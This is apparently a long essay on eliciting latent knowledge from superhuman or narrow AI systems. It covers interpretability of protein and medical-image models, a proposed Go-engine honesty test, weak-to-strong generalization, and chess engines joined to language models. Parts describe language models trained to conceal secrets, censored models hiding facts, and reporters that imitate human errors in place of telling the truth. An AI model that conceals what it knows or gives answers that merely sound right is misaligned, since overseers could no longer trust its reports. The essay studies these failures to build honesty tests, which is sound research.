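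A better test of the descriptions would use a motif that biologists discovered after the language model's training data ended. If ESMC has a feature for that motif, the describer should label it unfamiliar, or at least describe the pattern correctly without naming it. Researchers could also run the describer on random directions in the activations, to measure how often it assigns a meaning where there probably isn't one.

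### Unknown to the researcher or unknown to everyone

Sparse autoencoders have had some disappointing results with ordinary language models. Peng and colleagues describe one evaluation in which researchers tried to detect 113 known properties of text. Classifiers based on the autoencoders' features did no better than classifiers based on the original activations. After such results, an interpretability team at Google DeepMind gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

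Peng and colleagues reply that these evaluations tested the wrong thing. Other tools are better for finding a concept the researcher already has in mind, but sparse autoencoders are useful when the researcher doesn't know what to look for. They produce a list of candidate concepts, which the researcher can search for ones that predict an outcome, such as how many people click on a headline. The Alzheimer's study is a good example, because Goodfire's researchers had expected methylation to matter most and used the features to identify fragment length instead.

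Peng and colleagues call a concept "unknown" if the researcher could not have named it in advance as the answer, even though the concept itself may be familiar. Their argument gives good reason to use sparse autoencoders to choose among known ideas, but much less reason to expect them to find ideas that nobody has had. Onkar Gujral, who led a related study of protein models, says in MIT CSAIL's *Researchers glimpse the inner workings of protein language models* that studying how the models work internally could teach people new biology once the models are much more powerful.

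The list of features also depends on how researchers produce it. Adams and colleagues warn that different training data might produce different features. They also found that allowing fewer features to be active at once increased the number that respond to a single protein family. Kim and Nam add that the list depends on the choice of layer and the threshold for calling a feature active. If a new pattern disappears when one of these settings changes, it is more likely to be a product of the autoencoder than a fact about biology.

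Even a stable feature may represent information that the model doesn't use. Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, make this point about models of gene activity in cells. They simulated cells with 128 genes and chose which genes regulate which, so they could compare what a model relied on with the true answer. Researchers could test sparse autoencoders similarly by building a rule into artificial sequences and asking people who don't know the rule to work it out from the features.

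For real proteins, the most promising unmatched features are those that reappear in autoencoders trained on different data and change the model's predictions when researchers alter them, as the glycine features did. A laboratory could mutate the residues such a feature responds to and measure the effect on the protein. If the protein stopped working and no known motif explained why, biologists would have learned something new from the model.

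## Signals in medical images that doctors had not seen

Checking an unfamiliar protein feature can take months of laboratory work, but researchers can check predictions from some medical images against existing records. Hospitals record a patient's sex and registries record causes of death, both without anyone needing to look at the image. Researchers have used such records to train networks that find information specialists had not seen in photographs of the eye and slides of colon tumors. They then tried to work out what the networks were using and to teach it to people.

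### Sex in photographs of the retina

A fundus photograph shows the back of the eye. It includes the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, and the blood vessels that branch out from the disc. It also includes the macula, which is used for sharp vision and has the fovea at its center. Ophthalmologists have been looking at these structures since the mid-1800s.

Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, trained networks on photographs of the retina from 284,335 patients to predict facts from their records. The photographs came from UK Biobank, a health study of British volunteers, and EyePACS, an American service that screens people for diabetic eye disease. On new patients from each source, the network predicted sex with an AUC of 0.97 (guessing gives 0.5). For the UK Biobank patients,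 its age predictions were off by 3.3 years on average, compared with 7.1 years for guessing the average age every time. It predicted body mass index only slightly better than guessing the average would.

Ophthalmologists already knew that high blood pressure can affect the vessels of the eye. The prediction of sex was more surprising because they knew of no visible difference that could explain it. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, call it "previously inconceivable" to people who had spent their careers looking at retinas.

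### Checking for shortcuts

A network may predict correctly by using a shortcut, a cue that goes with the right answer in the training data but is unrelated to what the researchers want to study. For example, if one clinic saw mostly men and had its own kind of camera, a network could learn to predict sex by recognizing the camera. Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) report in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* that some ophthalmologists wondered, not very seriously, whether Poplin's network was detecting traces of mascara.

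UK Biobank used the same model of camera for everyone, so differences between camera models can't explain the result there. But Poplin and colleagues tested the network on patients from the same two programs that supplied the training data, so any other shortcut specific to those programs would have worked in the test too.

Korot and colleagues trained their own network on UK Biobank photographs and also tested it at Moorfields, a London eye hospital with a different camera and many more diseased eyes. Accuracy fell from 86.5% to 78.6%. Disease seems to account for most of the drop, because the network was right about 85.4% of the Moorfields eyes with a healthy fovea and 69.4% of the others. The network also got 77% right on 714 UK Biobank photographs that were too poor for specialists to grade. Korot and colleagues think the network detected variations in brightness too subtle for people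 to see. But it could also have done this well if part of the signal came from something other than anatomy, so the result does little to rule out a shortcut.

Confounding variables, which are related to both the image and the label, can also mislead researchers. Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2026), in *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, scored the eyes of 1,653 people on the Japanese island of Kumejima from masculine to feminine. Smokers had more masculine eyes on average, but the difference disappeared when the researchers compared men only with men and women only with women. Among the participants, 69.5% of the men and 15.1% of the women smoked, so guessing whether someone smoked from their sex alone would be right 77% of the time. A network trained to predict smoking might do well by recognizing sex, and this may explain part of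 Poplin's AUC of 0.71 for smoking.

Disease could confound the prediction of sex from retinal photographs, since men and women may get some eye diseases at different rates. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, 2025) used 2,967 photographs of eyes with diabetic damage, selected so that the men and women were similar in age, ethnicity, blood sugar and severity of disease. Two networks trained on about 2,000 of these photographs still predicted sex with AUCs of 0.72 and 0.75.

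The signal probably reflects a real difference between men's and women's eyes. Although no single check excludes every shortcut, the signal persisted across different hospitals and cameras and after matching for disease.

### Where the network looks and what it sees

Poplin and colleagues mapped the regions of the image that mattered most for each prediction. Ophthalmologists who didn't know which prediction a map was for reported that the maps for sex mainly highlighted the optic disc. The maps show where the information is, but not whether it comes from the disc's size, its color or the vessels that cross it.

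Dieck and colleagues covered parts of each photograph with gray squares and recorded how their own network's answer changed. The area around the optic disc mattered strongly in 80% of 120 photographs, and the center of the macula in about half.

They also tested a genetic explanation. Women usually have two X chromosomes, one of which is switched off at random in each cell, and this might arrange the light-sensitive cells in a patchwork that men lack. Women with Turner syndrome have only one X chromosome, so they would not have this patchwork. The network still classified 33 of 36 photographs from people with the syndrome as female, so it was probably using a different signal.

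Dieck and colleagues settled on the angle between two veins that leave the disc on the side nearest the nose. The 210 people who completed their online tutorial and quiz scored 54% on average, compared with 82.9% for the network.

Yamashita and colleagues got better results by combining 42 measurements, including vessel angles, the shape of the disc and the color of the retina at nine points. They identified sex correctly in 80.4% of the Kumejima eyes. Women's discs tended to be more oval, and their vessels tended to run closer to the fovea. The researchers contrast their result with 97% accuracy for deep networks, but that figure is Poplin's AUC rather than an accuracy. Korot's network was 86.5% accurate, so the gap may be smaller than this comparison suggests, though the populations differ. However, clinicians chose the 42 measurements, and nobody knows how many of them the networks use.

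### From a network to a lesson

Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, started instead from a network, which they trained only on photographs of healthy eyes so that it couldn't use differences in disease. With fewer than 5,000 photographs in all, it reached an AUC of only 0.66 on one test set and 0.73 on another. A copy trained on randomly shuffled labels did no better than chance.

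The researchers then had the network alter photographs so that it would classify them as more male or more female. The "male" versions gained thick, vessel-like tubes and a sharper optic disc. From these pictures and maps of important regions, the researchers formed 14 hypotheses. Nine held up on 100 new photographs, and five of those held up again on another 400. Men's vessels had a greater total length, more branches and more branching points, and covered more of the upper outer part of the retina. The area around the optic disc was darker in men.

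The second test was necessary. Men and women differed in the number of branches by 1.07 standard deviations in the first 100 photographs, but by only 0.27 in the next 400. Small samples often exaggerate the differences that researchers select from them.

Finally, 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of fundus photographs tried to pick the man's eye in 100 pairs, each with one man's eye and one woman's. After a lesson of about 15 minutes, which explained the features and gave them 50 practice pairs with the answers, they took the test again.

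| Group | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists | 51.6% | 65.9% |
| Non-experts | 52.0% | 66.2% |

Before the lesson, neither group did better than chance. Afterwards, the ophthalmologists did no better than the other group despite their years of practice, which suggests that the hard part was finding out what to look for. The lesson described the features in words, whereas the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero saw only its moves.

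The five features may not account for the whole improvement. If the number of branching points roughly follows a bell curve, someone who always picked the eye with more of them would be right about 58% of the time. Participants could have done better by combining several features, but they might also have learned other cues from the 50 practice pairs. A control group that practiced without hearing about the features would have shown how much the explanation contributed.

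The scores are comparable to an AUC, because both measure how often the man is correctly picked from a random pair. People therefore learned to pick the man about as well as Delavari's weak network. Poplin's network would get 97% of such pairs right on its own test data, and most of what it uses remains unexplained.

Newer models may help explain how sex can be predicted from retinal photographs. *Evaluation of Clinically Steerable Retinal Image Generation from Foundation Model Latent Spaces* (2026) reports that several general-purpose retinal models predict sex well, and that artificial photographs generated from such models' activations preserve the signal. If researchers could generate male and female versions of the same eye, they could measure the differences.

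### A dangerous pattern in colon tumors

After surgery for colon cancer, a pathologist examines thin slices of the tumor under a microscope. The findings help doctors decide who needs chemotherapy, but patients at the same stage often have very different outcomes.

Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, trained a network to predict survival from scanned slides of 3,652 stage II and III cases at a hospital in Graz, Austria. Pathologists outlined the tumor on some slides to train a separate network that located it, but nobody marked which parts looked dangerous. The labels came from death records. Training adjusted the risk score f(X) that the network gives to a patient's slides X, to maximize

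∏ e^f(Xᵢ) / Σⱼ e^f(Xⱼ).

The product has one factor for each patient i who died of the cancer, and the sum in that factor includes every patient j who was still under observation when patient i died. Each factor is the dead patient's share of the total risk at that moment. If two patients remain and have equal scores, the factor is 0.5. Increasing the score of the one who died by 1 raises the factor to 0.73.

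The network predicted five-year survival with an AUC of 0.70 on other patients from the same years and 0.69 on patients from later years. Standard information such as stage, grade and age explained only 18% of the variation in its scores. To find out what explained the rest, Wulczyn and colleagues used another network to sort small patches of the slides into 200 types by appearance. Together, the amounts of these types in each case explained 73% to 80% of the variation.

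One pattern had the highest average risk score, 2.76, compared with 0.97 for the next. It showed small clusters of abnormal tumor cells close to fat cells, and the researchers named it the tumor-adipose feature. The amount of this feature alone predicted survival with AUCs of 0.66 and 0.68, nearly as well as the whole network. Five people learned to recognize it in image patches with accuracies between 87% and 95.5%.

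Tumor depth might have explained the link between the feature and survival. A tumor that grows through the bowel wall reaches the fat outside it, and pathologists already knew that deeper tumors are more dangerous. Wulczyn and colleagues therefore compared only tumors in the same depth category, and the feature still predicted survival.

Another of the ten patterns that best explained the scores may be a shortcut. Pathologists described it as out-of-focus regions, mostly of low-grade tumor. It was associated with low risk scores in the first group of patients, but the association was not statistically significant in the later group. The low-grade tumor may explain the low scores, but a network could also learn from the blur if the hospital's older slides were blurrier and the patients they came from had different outcomes.

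### Pathologists test the feature

*Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification* (L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues, 2023) tested the feature at a hospital in Monza, Italy. Two pathologists studied example images, then scored 258 cases without knowing the patients' outcomes. They used microscopes and the original glass slides, so quirks of a scanner or neural network could not affect their scores.

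The pathologists found the feature widespread in 63 cases. These patients died at 1.87 times the rate of patients at the same stage without the feature (95% confidence interval 1.23 to 2.85). The ratio was still 1.79 after L'Imperio and colleagues also adjusted for age, sex, tumor grade and other variables. Patients with only one or a few areas of the feature had no clear increase in risk.

The result for deaths from the cancer itself is less certain because there were only 36 such deaths. The researchers had planned to count the feature as present if it was widespread or appeared in several places. By that definition, the feature was not significantly related to these deaths, though the widespread form on its own was.

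Before discussing their differences, the pathologists agreed in 90% of cases on whether the feature was widespread. By chance alone they would have agreed in about two thirds. Their agreement was at least as good as that usually reported for some features pathologists already use. But the study involved only two pathologists and one hospital, and it didn't test whether learning the feature helped them predict survival.

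Other pathologists found nearly the same thing without a neural network. They described areas where tumor cells directly touch fat cells and linked these areas to poor outcomes. According to *The SARIFA biomarker in the context of basic research of lipid-driven cancers*, they published this in the same year as Wulczyn and colleagues.

In *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker* (2024), Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues found direct contact between tumor and fat cells in 66.9% of the patches that Wulczyn and colleagues had published as examples of their feature. In tumors without direct contact, the network's feature didn't predict a worse outcome. There were only 138 such tumors, so the study could have missed a modest effect, but the human definition may be more precise. The overlap makes it less likely that the network's feature is a shortcut.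 It also means that the network found the feature only shortly before people did, if it was first at all.

Evidence from other hospitals is consistent with this finding. *Deep learning-based H&E-derived risk scores in colorectal cancer* covers more than 4,000 patients from four international groups and reports that direct contact between tumor and fat cells was more common in tumors that deep learning rated as high-risk. The meta-analysis *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)* also links this contact with worse outcomes, but all the studies it includes were retrospective, so they can't fully account for any differences in patients' treatments.

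### Records as ground truth

When doctors label the training images, their opinions usually also serve as the standard for testing, so a network that detected more than they did would appear to be making mistakes. Patient records avoid this problem because they don't depend on anyone's reading of the image. A network trained on them can surpass the doctors, which creates a knowledge gap, and its predictions can be tested against the records of patients left out of training.

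Researchers could test a reporter attached to a retinal network by training it on the answers of people who judge a patient's sex by looking at the photographs, while hiding the patients' recorded sex from it. They could then give it new photographs on which those people and the network disagreed, and see which of the two it followed. They could use the records to check which answers were right for thousands of photographs at almost no cost.

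Ophthalmologists without the lesson would be poor labelers for this test, because their answers are nearly random and give a reporter little to imitate. People who have had a lesson would be better, because they are right more often than chance and their mistakes probably follow a pattern. For example, they may take a man with few vessel branches for a woman. In Dieck's quiz, some photographs fooled everyone who judged them. According to the theorems of Friedl and colleagues, learnable mistakes like these are the kind that lead a reporter to simulate its labelers.

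Records can also be wrong or ambiguous. In one of Korot's test photographs, the person's reported sex differed from their genetic sex. The network's answer matched the genetic sex, but it counted as an error because it didn't match the reported sex.

Survival records are a weaker check because one patient's outcome can't show whether the network's estimate was right. A patient at high risk may still live, so researchers have to compare estimates with outcomes across hundreds of patients. The retinal network is better for testing single answers.

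## Why engines and predictors rarely answer questions in words

Soon after Paul Christiano and colleagues published the ELK report in December 2021, a reader suggested attaching a reporter to a narrow system, AlphaZero, because it already played better than any person. The reader imagined "AZELK", an AlphaZero that could explain why it chose a move or how it valued a position. Christiano's detailed reply is still a useful specification for such an experiment.

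### The AZELK proposal

Christiano thought AZELK was a good model for many parts of the problem. In the simplest version, one system would learn to play Go and to answer questions about positions at the same time, with people supplying the answers. The ELK report mostly discusses what to do if this simple approach fails. Christiano wanted to find out whether it does fail and, if so, to have an actual failure to work on.

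The people supplying the answers should be much worse at Go than the engine. Christiano suggested amateurs of about 10 kyu (casual club players) or weaker, and saw little benefit in using experts. He also left out the tree search and considered only a single evaluation by the value network. That evaluation alone has to be much better than the amateurs' judgment, or there is no knowledge gap to study.

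Christiano would have people ask about the board and not about the engine's motives. People might learn from AZELK that a group of stones is dead, but he didn't expect them to learn why the engine had chosen a move. This restriction makes the experiment much easier to score, because whether a group is dead doesn't depend on anybody's account of the engine's reasoning. The reader had also asked whether AZELK could expose a sabotaged AlphaZero, trained to play badly in certain situations, and Christiano doubted it.

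The questions should also use concepts that the labelers already have. The reader knew almost nothing about Go and wondered whether AZELK should teach its users the basics. Christiano considered that a different problem. An engine may know nothing that would be meaningful to someone who has never played, in which case ELK doesn't require it to say anything. For the same reason, he rejected the reader's idea of making the task harder by withholding human explanations. The system can learn what a word like "alive" refers to only from how people use it.

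Christiano's main reservation was that board games may not have much latent structure, meaning facts beyond what one can see. In the SmartVault, the missing diamond is a fact about the room that the footage doesn't show. In Go, whether a group will live follows from the rules and the stones in view. Christiano noted that people could settle many questions about Go with enough computation, or by judging a debate between AI systems. He worried more about questions for which neither method would work because the engine divides up the game differently from people. He suspected that such questions exist in Go but are subtle.

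The reservation applies less to the scientific models. A protein has a shape and a patient has a sex, whether or not anyone can infer them from a sequence or a photograph. These models are closer to the SmartVault in that respect, but there are fewer interesting questions to ask them than there are in Go, where a player can ask about groups, territory, threats and the value of a move in a single position.

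### Why so few systems have a reporter

Most narrow systems can't answer questions in words because nobody built them to. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, call chess engines "silent experts" because their networks output only move probabilities and the chances of a win, draw or loss. AlphaFold outputs coordinates. This limitation is fairly easy to address. KataGo's estimate of who will own each point and AlphaFold's confidence scores already answer one fixed question each, and a programmer can add another output for any question that has training labels. Several groups, including Bhaskar's, have also connected engines to language models.

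A more serious obstacle is that these systems learn without any text. Nothing in AlphaZero's training connects a pattern of activations with the word "alive", so people have to supply the connection, and they bring their own mistakes to it. But the lack of text also makes an engine attractive for this research. Its training included nothing people have written about Go, so any human opinion in a reporter's answers must have come from the reporter's own training.

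Training data for a reporter are scarce too. Bhaskar and colleagues note that records of expert play typically contain positions and moves without explanations. They got around this by having a program write and answer questions about the board, such as which pieces can give check. A program can produce as many of these questions as needed, but a person could answer them too, so they don't involve knowledge that people lack. For harder questions, researchers need either weak human labelers or a deep search. Neither takes very much labor or computation. An amateur who takes 20 seconds per question could answer 50,000 in about 280 hours.

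The scarcity therefore probably has more to do with a lack of demand. A biologist who wants a protein's structure is satisfied with coordinates, and a player preparing for a tournament can get a long way with KataGo's moves. Some Go players do want explanations. In the comments on Daniel Filan's *Challenge* (2021), which dared people to learn everything the best Go engine knows about Go, one player wrote that even professionals find it a problem that engines can't explain their moves. But a player who buys an engine with commentary can't easily tell an honest report from one that only sounds right to someone of their strength. Players would buy either kind, and only people who study honesty have a strong reason to check whether the commentary is honest.

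Some of an engine's knowledge may be impossible to put into words. A commenter called interstice argued in reply to Filan that an engine's knowledge could consist largely of facts like "this weighted sum of 20,000 features predicts who wins". The weights might be the ones that work best, with no shorter description. Interstice's other example was a chess tablebase, where it is unclear what there is to understand beyond the procedure that builds it.

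Christiano replied that a tablebase is an easy case if the goal is only to answer questions. People can use it to learn that a position is a win for White, which is a complete and honest answer even though nobody can memorize the table. In the same discussion, the commenter gjm was confident that the best Go engines contain knowledge of whether a given move kills a group. An engine may work this out by summing 20,000 features, but the question and answer are both in plain English. The fact that an engine's knowledge isn't in words is a good reason to expect poor explanations, as the grandmasters found with AlphaZero's concepts, but it is much less of an obstacle to reporting facts about the board.

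### A test with amateur Go players

An experiment along the lines of Christiano's reply could be fairly simple. Researchers would take KataGo's network without its search and keep its weights fixed. They would attach a small reporter that receives the network's activations and a marked group of stones, and answers whether the group will survive if both sides play well. They would train the reporter only on amateurs' labels for 50,000 groups.

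For the test, the researchers would use 10,000 new groups. They would again collect the amateurs' answers, but would take the correct answers from a deep search, leaving out any group whose fate the search couldn't settle. KataGo's ownership estimate would give the network's prediction for each group. The researchers would hide this estimate from the reporter and use it only for scoring.

Imagine that the amateurs are right about 8,000 of the groups and wrong about 2,000. The network is right about 99% of the groups that the amateurs judge correctly and 95% of those they misjudge. The possible reporters would then score as follows:

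| Reporter | All groups | Amateurs right (8,000) | Amateurs wrong (2,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 98.2% | 99% | 95% |
| Human simulator | 80% | 100% | 0% |
| Random guesses | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The last column separates them best. A real reporter might fall in between if, for example, it followed the network except where a group looked like one that amateurs usually misjudge. It might then score 40% in the last column, worse than guessing, and still do very well in the middle one. The researchers could confirm that a reporter was imitating amateurs by sorting the 2,000 groups by how many amateurs got them wrong. A simulator would do worst on groups where nearly all the amateurs made the same mistake, while a translator would do worst where the network itself has trouble.

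Engine errors would make an honest translator look like an imitator of amateurs on the 100 groups that the network and the amateurs both get wrong, because it would give the same answer they do. Jane Street's post on KataGo lists large fights and unusual shapes as weaknesses of modern engines, and amateurs probably misjudge many of the same positions. The hidden ownership estimate solves most of this problem. The network and the amateurs disagree about 1,980 groups, of which the network is right about 1,900 and the amateurs about 80. On all of these, a translator would give the network's answer and a simulator would give the amateurs', regardless of which is right.

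The deep search can also be wrong, since it relies on the same network. It might rate a ring of stones as safe when Pelrine could capture it. Researchers could check a sample of its results against exact solutions, or against problems that strong players have worked through by hand.

A reporter could also look like a simulator because the engine never learned the concept in question. KataGo learned to predict ownership, so it must carry some information about which groups survive, but a network trained only on moves and results might not keep track of this separately. Its reporter would then have nothing to translate and would learn whatever it could from the amateurs.

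To rule this out, the researchers could train an otherwise identical reporter on the correct answers. If it reached 95% on the groups the amateurs misjudge, the information was available and the reporter trained by amateurs did not report it. If it also did poorly, the experiment could not be used to judge honesty. Training another reporter on the correct answers, with only the board as input, would help show whether reporters can determine life and death without the engine.

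*Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*, a post Christiano wrote before the AZELK exchange, proposes a different split. It describes a hypothetical Go-playing AI that answers several kinds of question in English, such as whether a group is alive, which stone breaks a ladder (a running chase across the board) and which of two shapes is stronger. People would train it on accurate answers to some kinds of question. For the remaining kind, they would reward any answer that sounded plausible, then check whether the answers were also true.

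This version models a supervisor who is reliable on some subjects and ignorant of another, whereas the amateurs are somewhat unreliable on all subjects. A failure would also mean something different, since the system might bluff about shapes without having learned any particular human mistake. Both versions are worth running because people who supervise advanced systems will probably face both situations.

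### Gaps that researchers make on purpose

Most experiments on this problem have used language models, because they can already answer questions. Researchers have to create the knowledge gap, either by using a weak model as the labeler or by training a model to withhold information.

An early example of the weak-labeler approach came from OpenAI. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained small models from the GPT-4 family on the correct first moves of 50,000 chess puzzles. These models then labeled another 50,000 puzzles, mistakes included, and larger models trained on the labels. To measure the result, the researchers calculated

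PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak).

PGR stands for "performance gap recovered". "Weak" is the small model's accuracy, "student" is the accuracy of the large model trained on the small model's labels, and "ceiling" is the large model's accuracy when trained on correct answers. If these were 20%, 36% and 60%, the PGR would be 16/40, or 0.4. A student that copied the small model perfectly would have a PGR of 0.

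On the chess puzzles, the PGR was close to zero with the weakest supervisors but could exceed 0.4 when the student was only somewhat larger than its supervisor. For a given supervisor, PGR was lower for larger students. Some students of very weak supervisors did worse than the same model with no puzzle training, so bad labels can hide an ability the model already had. Burns and colleagues got better results by placing two models of intermediate size between the supervisor and the student, each of which labeled new puzzles for the next.

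Burns and colleagues were also looking for the human simulator. On language tasks, they measured how often the student agreed with its supervisor on the examples the supervisor got wrong, the same idea as the last column of the Go test. Larger students copied fewer of these mistakes. This is encouraging, but they point out that a student with unlimited training data would eventually imitate its supervisor perfectly. The Go test should therefore report scores for several lengths of training.

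Chess puzzles are also harder to interpret than a yes-or-no question, such as whether a group of stones lives in Go. If the teacher picks the wrong move, the student can disagree and still be wrong, because there are many other moves. Researchers still use chess puzzles. *Trust Functions* (2026), which tries to teach a student when to trust its weak teacher, describes each position as a list of pieces and squares and asks the model for the best move.

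Burns and colleagues name two ways their experiments may be too easy. The first is pretraining leakage, meaning that the large models had already been trained on good human answers. The chess games in their pretraining data were all between players rated at least 1800. The second is that a future model may represent very clearly what people would say, while GPT-4 probably had no ready-made representation of what a smaller model would say. Imitation may therefore be a more likely result with future models than it was in these experiments.

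A Go engine trained by self-play avoids the leakage, because its training includes no human games. But it makes the other problem worse. Its training doesn't require it to represent amateurs' opinions, so a reporter would have to learn them from scratch, while the truth about the group may be easy to read from the activations. Because these conditions favor honesty, an honest reporter on KataGo would be weak evidence that the same training works on a model that has learned a lot about people, and a dishonest one would be worrying. Researchers could make the test harder by training the engine to predict amateurs' moves as well as good ones. Bhaskar and colleagues cite chess networks, including Maia, that already predict the moves of people at a chosen level.

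The other approach is to train a model to hide information. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained 20 copies of a language model to play a game like Taboo, in which each copy gave hints about one word without saying it. The word never appeared in the training conversations, so each copy had to infer its word from the hints. Each copy also learned not to confirm a correct guess.

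Asking for the word directly never worked. After three turns of the game, the researchers began each model's reply with a phrase like "My secret word is", and 70% of the models revealed the word in at least one of ten attempts. The researchers also converted the activations of a late layer into word probabilities, and the secret word was among the top five candidates at least once for 75% of the models. The most successful method was to show the hints to another language model, which guessed the word for 95% of the models.

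That last result is far from the case of a superhuman engine, because the secret was a common English noun that anyone who read the hints could probably have guessed. Cywiński and colleagues call it a relatively simple form of hidden knowledge. They later trained models to hide an instruction or the user's gender, but people understand those too.

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) tests ways to get language models to reveal information they conceal. Qwen3, a family of Chinese models, has correct information about some politically sensitive subjects but learned in training to conceal it. The most effective methods were starting the model's reply for it, showing it examples of suitable answers and training it to be honest on other subjects. The test is more realistic than a word game because the researchers didn't plant the secret, but they could look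 up the facts themselves.

These experiments are useful because the researchers know exactly what the model is hiding and can score thousands of answers in a day. But these models were trained to withhold a particular thing, whereas a human simulator gives false answers only because its labelers would have given them. A method that gets a model to drop a denial it was trained to give may not correct a human simulator's false answers.

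Methods that don't use labels can also fail. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested ways of getting answers from a model on subjects that people can't judge. All of them did worse when the data contained a prominent feature other than truth, because they could pick up that feature instead. In a language model, one such feature could be what a person would believe. The paper warns that people might not notice the failure without correct answers to compare with.

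### General models that talk

Some general models can now answer questions in words and also exceed people at part of what they do. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, found with the company's model Claude. The newsletter Understanding AI reported it that month in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), so people can accept the theorem without trusting Claude. The check doesn't cover claims Claude might make without a proof, such as which other conjectures are true. Claude has also read much of what mathematicians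 believe about those conjectures, so its answer could be its own best estimate or a good imitation of theirs, and the two would usually agree. Researchers could record Claude's and mathematicians' answers now and compare them on the conjectures that somebody later proves or refutes.

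## Language models attached to chess and Go engines

Claude learned both mathematics and English from text, but a chess engine has learned only chess, so researchers who want it to answer in words have to connect it to a language model. Several groups did this in 2026. None of them set out to test honesty, but they built most of the tools such a test would need.

### Earlier commentary programs

Earlier programs also commented on chess games. As Bhaskar and colleagues recount, Jhamtani and colleagues trained one in 2018 on comments from an online chess forum, and in 2019 Zang and colleagues built one around a neural chess engine. In 2022 Lee and colleagues combined a language model with conventional engines, and in 2025 Kim and colleagues had a language model write commentary from concepts extracted from an engine. These programs explained moves they were given and didn't have to find the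 moves themselves.

Researchers often scored the comments by their overlap with what a person had written about the same move. A common measure, BLEU-2, counts shared words and shared pairs of neighboring words. A comment that repeats the person's mistake can therefore score higher than one that gives a correct reason the person never thought of.

### How QUEEN reads a chess network

In October 2026, Bhaskar and colleagues at Princeton presented QUEEN, which chooses a move and explains it. QUEEN joins a Leela Chess Zero network, whose weights stay fixed, to SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter general-purpose language model. SmolLM3 receives written instructions to produce an analysis but no written description of the board, so all its information about the position has to come from Leela's activations.

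The connection uses a method called cross-attention, which QUEEN borrows from models that describe pictures. At 16 points in SmolLM3, the program takes the activations h for the word in progress and computes a query q from them. From Leela's activations for each square s of the board, it computes a key kₛ and some information vₛ. It compares q with every key, then adds in the information from the squares that match best. Apart from a scaling constant, the calculation is

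h′ = h + tanh(α) · Σ aₛvₛ, where aₛ = exp(q · kₛ) / Σ exp(q · kₜ).

The weights aₛ add up to 1 over the board. The number α starts at zero, so the connection initially has no effect, but its influence grows gradually during training. Leela's early layers feed SmolLM3's early layers, and Leela's late layers feed SmolLM3's later layers.

Training begins with four stages of questions that a program writes and answers. The first stage covers where the pieces are, such as which ones stand on the g-file. The second covers what they can do, such as which captures they can make. The third and fourth repeat these two kinds of question for the position after a given sequence of one to eight moves. These stages train only the connection and some new vocabulary for pieces and squares.

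On new positions, the model located pieces correctly 99.97% of the time, both for the present position and for later ones. It answered questions about moves, captures and checks correctly 99.0% of the time for the present position and 96.1% for later ones. These answers follow from the rules and the position, which Leela receives as input, so they show that the connection works but not that it transmits any of Leela's judgment.

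Bhaskar and colleagues got better evidence by comparing the language model with a copy that read a written list of the pieces instead of Leela's activations. After the next step of training, they tested both on 1,000 tactical puzzles, counting a move as a mistake if it lowered the expected score by at least 10 percentage points. The version connected to Leela avoided a mistake on its first move in 73.9% of the puzzles, compared with 9.7% for the copy.

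### Merging explanations of later positions

At that point the model could answer questions but had not been trained on full explanations. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model from OpenAI, wrote explanations for 15,000 positions, and Bhaskar and colleagues trained their model on the 8,602 explanations whose recommended move was legal and not a mistake.

They then improved the model in seven rounds. In each round, the model analyzed a position and named three promising moves, then separately analyzed the position after each move. Another language model, Qwen3.8-27B, merged these three analyses into one explanation of the original position, with instructions to add nothing. The merged explanations became the training data for the next round. The model learned to produce in one step the kind of explanation that had taken it several, much as AlphaZero's network learns from the results of its own search.

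The merging follows a simple rule for the value v of a position p to the player whose turn it is:

v(p) = max −v(pₘ),

where pₘ is the position after move m. Suppose the three later positions are worth −2.25, +1.03 and +2.68 pawns to the opponent. The first move is then the best, and the original position is worth +2.25. The explanation has to recommend that move and describe why the others are worse.

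Stockfish checks the moves throughout. If all three suggestions are poor, it replaces the worst with a good one. If the model recommends a mistake in one of the later positions, the program starts again from that position, and repeats this until it finds a position that the model misjudges but whose continuations the model handles correctly. The program keeps the merged explanation only if its main line improves on the model's earlier one. Stockfish also replaces the numerical evaluation with its own.

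The model's rating rose from 1782 to 2024, 2187, 2346 and 2539, fell to 2434, and then rose to 2559 and 2697. These ratings are on the scale of the chess site Lichess, where the median grandmaster is rated 2730 in blitz. Each is based on 32 games against eight engines of different strengths, so it could easily be 70 points too high or too low. The drop in the fifth round and the difference between QUEEN and the median grandmaster may both be noise, but the overall gain of 915 points is far too large to be noise.

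The researchers also trained a version without GPT-5.6 Sol's explanations. It started from sentences that a program assembled from Stockfish's old hand-designed evaluation, such as a statement that a knight move "leaves the opponent's white pawn on e4 hanging". After three rounds this version reached 2497, compared with 2346 for the main version, so the model didn't need explanations written by a general model to learn to play well.

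### Good moves with doubtful reasons

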